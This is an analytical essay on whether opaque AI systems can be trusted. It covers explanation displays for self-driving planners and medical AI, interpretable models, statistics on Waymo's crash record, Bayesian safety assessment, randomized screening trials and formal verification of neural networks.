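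The researchers replaced that last layer with two new ones. A concept classifier turns the embedding into a probability for each named concept, such as "close to cyclist", and a new reward layer uses these probabilities to score the paths. The classifier learned from 130 million labelled scenes, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. The researchers also trained CW-Net to imitate the original planner's decisions, so that the car would drive much as before. Tomov writes that driving ability differed by less than 1% in benchmarks against leading driving algorithms.

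In one test on a private track, a Motional robotaxi stopped every time it approached a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. But the display showed a low value for "close to cyclist", and the driver became more cautious. Later analysis showed that this caution was justified. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* explains that the car's perception software had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner was not set up to receive information about cyclists. The planner kept choosing unsafe paths, and a separate backup system braked each time.

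Without the display, every successful stop would have strengthened the driver's false belief, and the driver might not have discovered the mistake until the backup failed. This is good evidence that an explanation can correct a false expectation even when the car's behaviour seems to confirm it.

The example is weaker as a demonstration of looking inside a neural network. The planner lacked an input, which an engineer could have discovered by checking what inputs it received. The display helped by giving someone a reason to check. But it could not show what had stopped the car, because the backup was not part of the planner.

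Two online studies tested whether other people could use the explanations. One involved nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts, and the other, with 99 participants, compared the concepts with a display of the car's speed and steering. The explanations improved people's predictions of what the car would do, and in the larger study this included surprising events. An earlier version of the paper reported results from 120 online participants, whose average agreement with the driver's mistaken belief was 3.37 with the explanation and 5.46 without it.

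Such corrections could be valuable because drivers often overestimate what automated driving systems can do, as Li, Gao and colleagues point out in *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*. But predicting a car's behaviour from a recording is easier than supervising a car on the road. The 99-person study used public-road recordings made while a person was driving, and participants did not have to take over. The Rundown reports that the project's web page calls CW-Net a proof of concept, tested in few scenarios and with one type of planner. The page also mentions that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 30 metres while its driver studies a display for two seconds. No study has yet shown that CW-Net reduces crashes.

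### How much does "faithful" promise?

CW-Net's design guarantees, on a public road as well as on a track, that its explanations reflect the concepts the planner uses to choose a path, but not that those concepts match what is on the road. In the cone test, the display accurately showed that the planner had registered a stopped vehicle when there was none. An engineer can learn from this that the planner has made an error, whereas a passenger will probably look for a stopped vehicle.

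The earlier version of the paper put the precision of the concepts at 23%. In other words, when the classifier reported a concept, that concept was really present in fewer than one case in four. A figure this low does not make the classifier useless, because many of the concepts are rare. Suppose a cyclist is nearby in 1% of scenes, and the classifier recognises 90% of these but also gives a false alarm in 3% of the others. Its precision is then

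(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.03) ≈ 23%

This classifier misses few cyclists, and a low value is strong evidence that it has not registered one. A high value is much less informative, and a driver who sees three false alarms for every correct one will probably start to ignore the display.

Low precision also suggests that the concepts may be misnamed. The reward layer receives only a number, not the words "close to cyclist". If that number often rises when no cyclist is near, it must also respond to something else, perhaps pedestrians or narrow objects in general. The display would then show the true cause of the car's behaviour under a misleading name.

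Removing the cone was one test in one place. A few situations on a closed course cannot establish that a concept means the same thing in rain, at night and in heavy traffic. Engineers would have to run many such tests in each of those conditions.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Medicine has larger experiments, and some measure what people do when the AI is wrong. In the best known, published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues showed written cases with chest X-rays to 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023. The clinicians had to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing each patient's breathing failure. They saw two cases without AI and six with it. The researchers had deliberately biased the model in three of those six.

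The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that one biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw image explanations, which in the biased cases highlighted irrelevant parts of the picture, so an attentive clinician could have noticed that something was wrong.

| | Change in accuracy from the baseline of 73.0% |
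|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost when they used the biased model, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The confidence interval for this effect runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the experiment neither rules out a moderate benefit nor shows that explanations did harm. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), which argues for abandoning much of this research, cites the 9.1-point loss among clinicians who had explanations as evidence that explanations can be counterproductive. It omits the larger loss among clinicians who had none.

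### What later trials found

In most newer trials, explanations made people somewhat more willing to follow the AI, whether or not it was right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment from November 2026, found for example that explanations in ordinary language improved people's overall use of AI advice by 2 to 4 percentage points. But when the advice was wrong, people correctly overrode it in 40.0% of cases without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the much smaller *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who had seen a wrong prediction were right about 34% of the time, both before and after they read the explanation.

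How much explanations help depends on how often the AI is right. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a 2025 study with 76 dermatologists, accuracy rose from 79.9% with plain AI support to 82.7% with explanations. With explanations, 34 of the dermatologists did better and 20 did worse.

A 2024 experiment with chest X-rays compared two kinds of explanation. Local explanations marked the relevant part of the patient's own image, and global ones drew on typical examples. When the AI was right, physicians were correct in 92.8% of cases with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones, according to the Radiological Society of North America. When the AI was wrong, they were correct in 23.6% and 26.1% of cases, respectively. Physicians tended to trust the AI faster with local explanations, whatever the quality of its advice.

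A heat map is hard to use as a check because a doctor needs to know roughly the right answer to judge whether the map highlights the right area. If the model wrongly reports pneumonia and the map highlights a shadow on the lung, it looks the same as a map that accompanies a correct diagnosis. The map can expose an error when it highlights a shoulder or a label in the corner of the image, but Jabbour's experiment suggests that even then many busy clinicians will not act on it.

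The most favourable result for written explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases, either without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, a model now several generations old. Radiologists who saw a step-by-step explanation scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors.

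The details only partly support that conclusion. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its steps, compared with 75% when it did not, so some radiologists received better advice. The step-by-step format still did better after adjusting for this, but it had no significant benefit in the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. When both the diagnosis and the reasons were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version 30.4% of the time and the plain diagnosis 30.6% of the time. The figure was 80% when the wrong diagnosis headed a list of five possibilities, each with a short justification.

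Heat maps appeared to protect radiologists from false AI recommendations in an Italian study led by Filippo Pesapane. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, first without AI, then with it, and finally with AI and heat maps. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that when the AI's recommendation came first, the radiologists followed these false recommendations in 36.1% of cases without heat maps and 17.8% with them.

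That is a large improvement, but the study design doesn't rule out other causes. The radiologists always saw the heat maps last, after reading the same mammograms twice, although at least a month passed between readings. The errors were also artificial. If the heat maps came from the unaltered model, they could have contradicted the altered recommendation and revealed the error, whereas a model that makes a real mistake would produce a heat map that matches it.

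Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 33 that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six studies directly tested safety, for example by including cases that the AI had got wrong. Two of these found a benefit, two found harm, and the other two found mixed results or no effect.

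Some of the better studies in the review are discouraging. Among 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans, AI raised accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. When the heat maps prompted a surgeon to change a decision, 31% of the changes were wrong. In a hospital emergency department, 45 physicians used an accurate model with heat maps on real patients and changed none of their diagnoses. In another study, 27 eye specialists often thought they understood the explanations better than they did.

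Explanations that make doctors compare alternatives look more promising. One protocol presented evidence both for and against a diagnosis, and another showed similar past cases instead of colouring the image. Both improved accuracy, and Ud Din and colleagues suggest that they work because doctors have to weigh the alternatives themselves. But these studies had only 10 and 16 participants, and in the chest X-ray experiment, typical examples did worse than marked images when the AI was right.

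The effect of explanations also depends on the user's experience. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin disease in which explanations from language models increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research in which less experienced clinicians also gained the most from explanations. Explanations may therefore help less experienced users most when the AI is right, but also mislead them most when it is wrong.

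### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should build models people can read instead of explaining black boxes. Her main argument is that a post-hoc explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong. If it always matched the model, the developer could use the explanation instead of the black box. If it matches in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and the user does not know which ones they are.

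This argument is strongest against a second model built to imitate the first. It applies less well to Grad-CAM or SHAP, which summarise a calculation and are not meant to reproduce it. Rudin separately objects that heat maps show which parts of an image a network used but not how it used them. In her example, the heat maps for the labels "husky" and "flute" look almost the same on a photograph of a dog, so an explanation of the wrong answer would have looked as reasonable as an explanation of the right one.

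Rudin calls the conflict between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data in which each input already has a meaning, such as age or blood pressure. She argues that if many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Developers who can read a model can also find and correct errors in their data, which may make the final model more accurate. One of her examples is a short list of rules that predicts whether an offender will be arrested again from age, sex and the number of earlier offences. On data from Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary program with 137 questions.

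For tables of meaningful inputs, the evidence mostly supports Rudin's view. The review of clinical prediction models by Christodoulou and colleagues, described earlier, found no average advantage for complex methods. In the pneumonia study, Caruana's readable model scored 0.857 and a large collection of decision trees scored 0.846, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Sven Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of readable model with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and concluded that there was no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

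Images are harder, because a single pixel has no meaning that a rule could use. Models built on named concepts are the nearest equivalent, and their results vary with the task. The concept bottleneck models that Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020 graded knee X-rays slightly more accurately than an ordinary network, but made more errors when identifying bird species, about 20% compared with 17.5%. One likely reason is that doctors already grade knees by a few named features, while a list of bird features leaves out details that a network can use.

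CW-Net's difference of less than 1% suggests that named concepts need not make driving much worse either. But this result does not show that a car can do without a black box, because CW-Net keeps nearly all of a trained neural network and makes only the last stage readable. Rudin would presumably consider this better than explaining the planner afterwards, but nobody has yet shown that a fully readable system can drive as well from raw camera images.

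Even a fully readable model may not help users notice its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked about 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some participants saw how the model calculated its price, and others saw only the result. Those who saw a simple formula were better at predicting the model's answers. But when the model was badly wrong about an unusual apartment, people who saw the calculation were less likely to correct it, apparently because the extra numbers distracted them.

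The researchers who discovered the asthma rule had medical knowledge, plenty of time and a model that no hospital was yet using on patients, so they could look for rules that made no sense and ask why. Motional's engineers could likewise remove the cone and drive up to the same spot again. A safety driver with a second or two to react, or a doctor with a full waiting room, cannot investigate this way.

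## Can testing and operating records replace a view inside?

Assessors who cannot follow how a system decides can still count how often it fails. Insurers price car policies this way without knowing how each driver makes decisions, and Durán and Jongsma, who defend black boxes in medicine, hold that a reliable record can justify trust. How much a record establishes depends on how rare the failure is. A few weeks of driving can show that a fleet has too many minor collisions, but it may take years to show that it has too many fatal ones.

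### How many miles without a death?

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more often than human drivers. The US rate at the time was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Let *F* be the probability of a death in any one mile, and *R* = 1 − *F* the probability of a mile without one. If every mile carries the same risk and no mile affects another, the probability of driving *n* miles without a death is *R*ⁿ.

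A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers might get through a short test by luck. Testers who want a confidence level *C* of 95% have to drive so far that such a fleet would have only a 5% chance of a clean record. They set *R*ⁿ equal to 1 − *C* and solve for *n*:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

Here the numerator is ln(0.05), or about −2.996, and the denominator is ln(0.9999999891), or about −0.0000000109. Dividing them gives 275 million miles. When failures are rare, *n* at 95% confidence is close to 3/*F*, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three.

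This is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. A count of *x* deaths varies by chance by about √*x*, so estimating the rate to within 20% at 95% confidence requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that means driving 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles and 400 years to drive 8.8 billion.

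Waymo's cars now drive over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, they would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months, but 8.8 billion would take 42 years. Injuries are much easier to study. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury, or about a week of Waymo's driving, would be enough.

### Waymo's record and its benchmark

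Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
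| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The results have been stable. In June, Waymo (2026) had reported a 94% reduction in serious crashes over 220 million miles through March.

The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on very few events. Waymo's percentages imply about three such crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. A fleet with a true average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 could plausibly have had three, so the true reduction might be only 85%. Waymo also lists a crash as "unknown" in this category until it obtains the police report. Two more confirmed cases would lower the reduction to 91%, which would still be large.

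Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash records and official estimates of how far people drive in each county. The benchmark includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where Waymo's own cars have driven few miles so far. None of the cities gets much snow, so the comparison includes little driving in snow.

A US government study estimated that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo divides the police count by 0.68. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the counts for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

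Another adjustment accounts for location. Suppose human drivers have four crashes per million miles in a city centre and one in the suburbs. If they drive a quarter of their miles in the centre, their average is 1.75. A robotaxi fleet that drives three quarters of its miles in the centre should be compared with a benchmark of 3.25, and Waymo weights its benchmark in this way. Crashes are also more common late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the mileage estimates are annual averages.

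### Who has checked the figures?

Waymo's researchers have published the method and an analysis of the first 56.7 million miles in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The journal does not review each new release, but anyone can download the crash list and mileage and repeat the calculation. Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan's transportation institute, said in Waymo's June announcement that the consistency across cities strengthens the conclusions.

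The most independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes of driverless and supervised test cars from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% would have been reported by this standard, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars over 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas would have had about 203 such crashes over that distance, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

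The two studies differ most on San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with drivers in the whole urban area, including Oakland, and did not weight by district. Their human injury-crash rate for Los Angeles is 1.73 per million miles, close to Waymo's benchmark of 1.69 without the correction for unreported crashes. For San Francisco, their rate is 1.27, while Waymo's benchmark is about 4.6. Waymo's 90% reduction in injury crashes there therefore depends heavily on how it weights the districts. Even against the lower rate, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but that figure is based on only five crashes.

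Teoh and colleagues were not fully independent of Waymo either. They took the mileage from the company and used crash descriptions that companies had supplied with parts blacked out. Their data end in 2024, before the software release that led to the school-bus recall. No such study is possible for Waymo's competitors, because Waymo is the only company that publishes its mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

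Zipper (2026) argued in January, in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, that the question was open and that there are better ways to prevent crashes in any case. Quartz, summarising a *Los Angeles Times* article, reports complaints that the cars drive only on roads mapped in advance, that there have been too few severe crashes to draw conclusions from, and that Waymo or its partners produced much of the evidence. The IIHS study has since weakened the last complaint. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that NAMIC, an insurers' association, wants claims data, including the cause of each crash and the cost of repairs, before its members charge different rates for automated miles.

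A 25-million-mile study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Unlike crash counts, insurance claims reflect who was liable.

Empty cars also distort the comparison, because nobody inside them can get hurt. Waymo drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). In the IIHS study, 81% of crashes involving empty Waymo cars caused only property damage, compared with 55% when someone was on board. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by 82%, as much as crashes with injuries did. Empty seats therefore cannot account for most of the difference.

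The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it is the right comparison for estimating how a city's injury figures would change if robotaxis replaced ordinary traffic. It does not show how Waymo compares with a sober and attentive driver, and Waymo acknowledges that nobody knows how many miles such people drive. Teoh and colleagues add that a lower crash rate than humans have does not by itself make a driverless car "safe".

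The record also partly counters Robbins's view that opaque machines should not share the road with pedestrians. Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected from the benchmark. Banning such cars in these cities would probably have left more pedestrians injured.

### The fatal crashes

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Even if nobody had died in a crash with a Waymo car in 271.3 million miles, the failure-free formula would only show, with 95% confidence, that the death rate was below 1.10 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. For the 220 million miles through March, the limit would have been 1.36.

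People have died in at least three crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. The first was in San Francisco in January 2025. An empty Waymo had stopped at a red light when a speeding car driven by a human hit the vehicles waiting there, killing one person. NHTSA (2025) lists the Waymo's speed as zero, and Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* concludes that the crash was not Waymo's fault.

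In September 2025, a Waymo in Tempe, Arizona, was slowing to turn right and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcycle hit its rear corner, according to the crash report NHTSA published. Another car then hit the fallen rider, who died, and that car's driver reportedly fled (Particle News, *motorcyclist dies after tempe crash involving waymo robotaxi and hit and run*). In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, police said (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026).

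A fair comparison has to count human drivers' crashes the same way, regardless of who was at fault. In the data that Teoh and colleagues collected, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles on city streets, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. They were in two, if the crashes in San Francisco and Tempe were the only fatal ones in Waymo's five areas through June 2026. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 6% chance of two or fewer, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The figures are encouraging, but a few more fatal crashes would change the result.

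### New software, new cities and rare events

The formula assumes that every mile carries the same risk, which is true only if the car and the roads stay the same. Waymo's cars drove their 271.3 million miles on many software releases, most of which are no longer in use. If a new release drove for three months, or about 52 million miles, without a death, the rule of three would still allow a death rate as high as 5.8 per 100 million miles, about five times the US rate. Waymo pools its releases because smaller samples would give less certain results, but the pooled figure is an average of past releases, and the current release's risk may differ.

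Waymo replies, in effect, that the record tests how it develops software, and that a process that has worked for years will probably work for the next release. This is reasonable as long as the process changes slowly. But that process did not catch the fault behind the school-bus recall, and the fault did not appear in Waymo's crash statistics because it had caused no collisions.

A new city raises the same problem. By March, Waymo's cars had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta without a serious crash. Waymo estimated that human drivers would have had about 1.2 over that distance, but a fleet no safer than those drivers would have had a 30% chance of the same result. That record is too short to show a fall in serious crashes, though one might be inferred from the statistically significant fall in injury and airbag crashes there.

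That inference holds only if minor and serious crashes are correlated, as they are for human drivers. An opaque system may have faults that cause no minor crashes before a serious one. In October 2023, a driverless car from Waymo's competitor Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and Cruise stopped its driverless service within weeks. A count of minor crashes could not have predicted this incident.

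Rare situations are the hardest to assess, even with a long record. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 includes a police officer directing traffic by hand. In 271.3 million miles, the cars would have driven about 27,000 such miles. Even if they had handled every one correctly, their true failure rate on such miles could still be as high as one in 9,000. Such failures would barely change the failure rate across all miles, though they could be serious for the officers.

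An operating record also does not show why crashes happened. Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, 88 in all, were rear-end collisions. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rarely hit the vehicle in front. Other drivers rear-ended them 40% less often than they did human-driven cars, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the drivers who hit Waymo's cars were presumably inattentive. Others may have had no time to react because the Waymo braked for something that was not there, as Motional's car did. These causes call for different remedies, but a count of crashes does not distinguish between them.

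### What assessors believed before the first mile

Before a car goes on the road, engineers have already tested its parts, run simulations and looked for hazards. Strigini (2025) accepts Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, but finds it more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence assessors already had. This is a Bayesian approach, in which each new piece of evidence revises an earlier probability.

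Strigini and Bev Littlewood made this argument about aircraft software in 1993. Regulators wanted high confidence that the software would cause no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, testing would have to last three billion hours, so the flights a manufacturer can make before approval barely change how safe people already believed the software to be.

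Xingyu Zhao, Strigini and colleagues later applied the approach to driverless cars. It is hard for assessors to state how probable they consider every possible death rate, so the method asks for much less. They might say only that they are confident to degree *θ* that the rate is no higher than some very good value *ε*. The method then makes the least favourable assumption that fits this statement: the rate is either exactly *ε* or just above *p*, the highest rate they would accept. After *n* miles without a death, their confidence that the car meets the limit is at least

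*θ*e^(−*εn*) / [*θ*e^(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*pn*)]

Suppose the limit *p* is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and *ε* is a tenth of that. Three assessors watch the same car but start with different degrees of confidence.

| Confidence before driving | Confidence after 275 million miles without a death | Miles needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62% | 524 million |
| 50% | 94% | 300 million |
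| 90% | 99% | 76 million |

A short test barely changes any assessor's confidence. Google's test cars, which later became Waymo's, had driven 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote. Driving that distance without a death would raise the middle assessor's confidence from 50% to 50.3%.

Opacity removes some of the usual grounds for confidence in a system before it has a driving record. An engineer who has read a braking rule and traced it to its requirements may reasonably start out 90% confident. If the same engineer can start at only 50% with a neural network, making up the difference takes another 224 million miles, or about a year of driving by Waymo's whole fleet. A record can make up for not seeing inside a system, but the public bears the risk while those extra miles are driven.

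The method's result is only as reliable as the starting figure. An assessor who claims 90% without good reason will reach a wrong conclusion sooner, and readable code does not guarantee good reasons, as the 737 MAX showed. Evidence from elsewhere, such as the record of an earlier release that behaves much like the new one, can also raise the figure for an opaque system. Strigini reports that his group has since extended the method to cars that change or drive in new conditions, but strong claims remain hard to prove.

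He also distinguishes between judging a vehicle after years of service and deciding beforehand whether to allow it. Most large airliners have had low accident rates, but a regulator needs to know whether a new type will be one of the few that kill many people before engineers find the fault. A developer who retrains a driving model every few months raises that question each time.

### Screening, sepsis and acne

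In medicine, researchers can build a better benchmark by randomly assigning patients to care with or without a system, so that the two groups otherwise differ only by chance, and then comparing their outcomes. They do not need to weight districts, correct for unreported cases, or understand the model.

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a breast-screening program called Transpara. From April 2021 to December 2022, researchers led by Kristina Lång of Lund University randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations with a score of 10, and one read the rest. The procedure with Transpara required 44% fewer readings, and radiologists found 338 cancers using it, compared with 262 using the standard procedure.

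Finding more cancers does not always benefit patients, since some would never have caused harm. The researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening is due. Screening missed many of these. Jessie Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2026 that the group screened with AI had 82 interval cancers and the other group had 93, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The true effect of using AI could be anywhere from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance that up to 20% more would be acceptable, so the trial showed that screening with the program was not much worse, and it may have been better.

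The trial provides strong evidence about outcomes, and nobody had to know how Transpara reached its scores to get it. But the evidence applies to one version of the program, used by radiologists in one country, and newer versions were on sale before the results came out. A hospital that buys a newer version has to assume, as with Waymo's releases, that it performs at least as well as the one tested, and cannot check this by inspecting the model.

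Epic's sepsis score shows what can happen when hospitals skip this step. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it when Wong and colleagues published the outside test described earlier, which found much lower accuracy than Epic had reported. The score would have raised an alert for 18% of hospital stays, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. Doctors could have discovered this by counting alerts and cases, without seeing the formula. Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data.

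A pilot in Utah reduces physician review as the system's operating record grows. Since October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health has been allowed to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of skin treatments. According to *Becker's Hospital Review*, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

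The failure-free formula also works for patients. If the physician finds no errors among the first 100, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, and from then on patients receive their prescriptions before anyone has checked them. If there are none among 500, the limit is

*F* = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.6%

With 10,000 patients, that could mean 60 wrong prescriptions. This may be acceptable for acne creams, since most mistakes would cause a rash or do nothing. The same 500 clean cases would be poor evidence for a system that prescribes blood thinners, where an error can kill. They are also too few to rule out rare dangers. If one patient in 10,000 has a serious disease that looks like acne, there is only a 5% chance that the first 500 patients include one.

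The formula counts only the errors that the reviewer notices. A physician who works from the same photographs and answers as the AI may make the same mistake, and would then record a wrong decision as correct. Following up patients some weeks later would catch some of these cases, as counting interval cancers did in Sweden. The weekly sample is also useful because if Nolla changes the model, the first 500 cases apply only to the old one, and only new checks can show whether the new one is worse.

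### Is there a comparable record for drones?

No public record for drones appears to be comparable to Waymo's. A death rate needs a count of accidents and a measure of exposure, such as miles or hours flown. US rules require operators of small drones to report accidents that cause a serious injury or more than $500 of damage to other people's property, but most operators do not have to report how much they fly.

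Zipline, which delivers medical supplies and shopping by drone, says its drones have flown more than 100 million miles without causing a serious injury. If so, this puts the rate of serious injuries below 3 per 100 million miles. But there is no human benchmark to compare it with, and outsiders cannot weight the miles by location as Waymo does. Location matters because a drone that falls on a suburb of Dallas is more likely to hit someone than one that falls on farmland in Rwanda.

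New software can make a drone's operating record a less reliable guide to its safety, just as it can a car's. In December 2024, two of Amazon's delivery drones fell about 200 feet at a test site in Oregon. Bloomberg, citing NTSB documents, reported that faulty lidar readings in the rain had caused the software to register a landing in mid-air and stop the propellers. A recent update had made such readings more likely, and the miles flown before that update could not have revealed the danger.

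For military drones, even the totals are not public. There are no public figures, for example, on how often Auterion's guidance kits have followed the wrong vehicle after losing the radio link. Armies have obvious reasons to keep such numbers secret, and they may not have them at all, since it can be impossible to inspect what a drone hit.

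## Can proofs and safety layers contain a component nobody understands?

Neither proofs nor safety layers require anyone to understand how a learned component produces its outputs. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated range, including inputs that no car or drone has encountered, while operating records cover only situations that have already occurred. Where engineers cannot prove enough about the component, they can surround it with simpler software that limits what it can do.

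### Proving that an output never occurs

Formally verifying a neural network means proving that no input in a stated range gives a forbidden output. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) points out that a test checks one input, while a proof covers the whole range. A program called a verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in the range that does give a forbidden output. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property. If it finds one, engineers have a specific failure to work on.

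Take a tiny network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1, and the output

max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) + max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

Suppose that an output above 1.2 is forbidden. The quickest method works out the range of each part separately. Both *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 lie between −1 and 1, so each max term is at most 1 and the output is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that the output never exceeds 1.2, because it allows for both terms reaching 1 at once, which would need *x*₂ to be both 0 and 1.

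A better method keeps track of the inputs. For any *z* between −1 and 1, max(0, *z*) is never above the straight line (*z* + 1)/2. Replacing each term with this line cancels *x*₂ and leaves *x*₁ + 0.5, so the output is at most 1.5, which is closer but still above 1.2.

Checking the cases separately settles the matter:

- neither term is positive: the output is 0
- only the first is positive: the output is *x*₁ − *x*₂, at most 1
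- only the second is positive: the output is *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1, at most 1
- both are positive: the output is 2*x*₁ − 1, at most 1

The true maximum is therefore 1, and these four cases cover infinitely many inputs. But the number of cases can double with every unit, so a network with 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. To limit this growth, modern verifiers compute bounds first and split into cases only where the bounds are too loose. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that verifiers for large networks usually do not guarantee a definite answer. They still should not certify a false property, but they may report "unknown" for a true one.

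### The ACAS Xu networks

The founding case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was too large for the certified computers on board. They explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that needed less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network had 300 units in six layers and took in five numbers: the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scored five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

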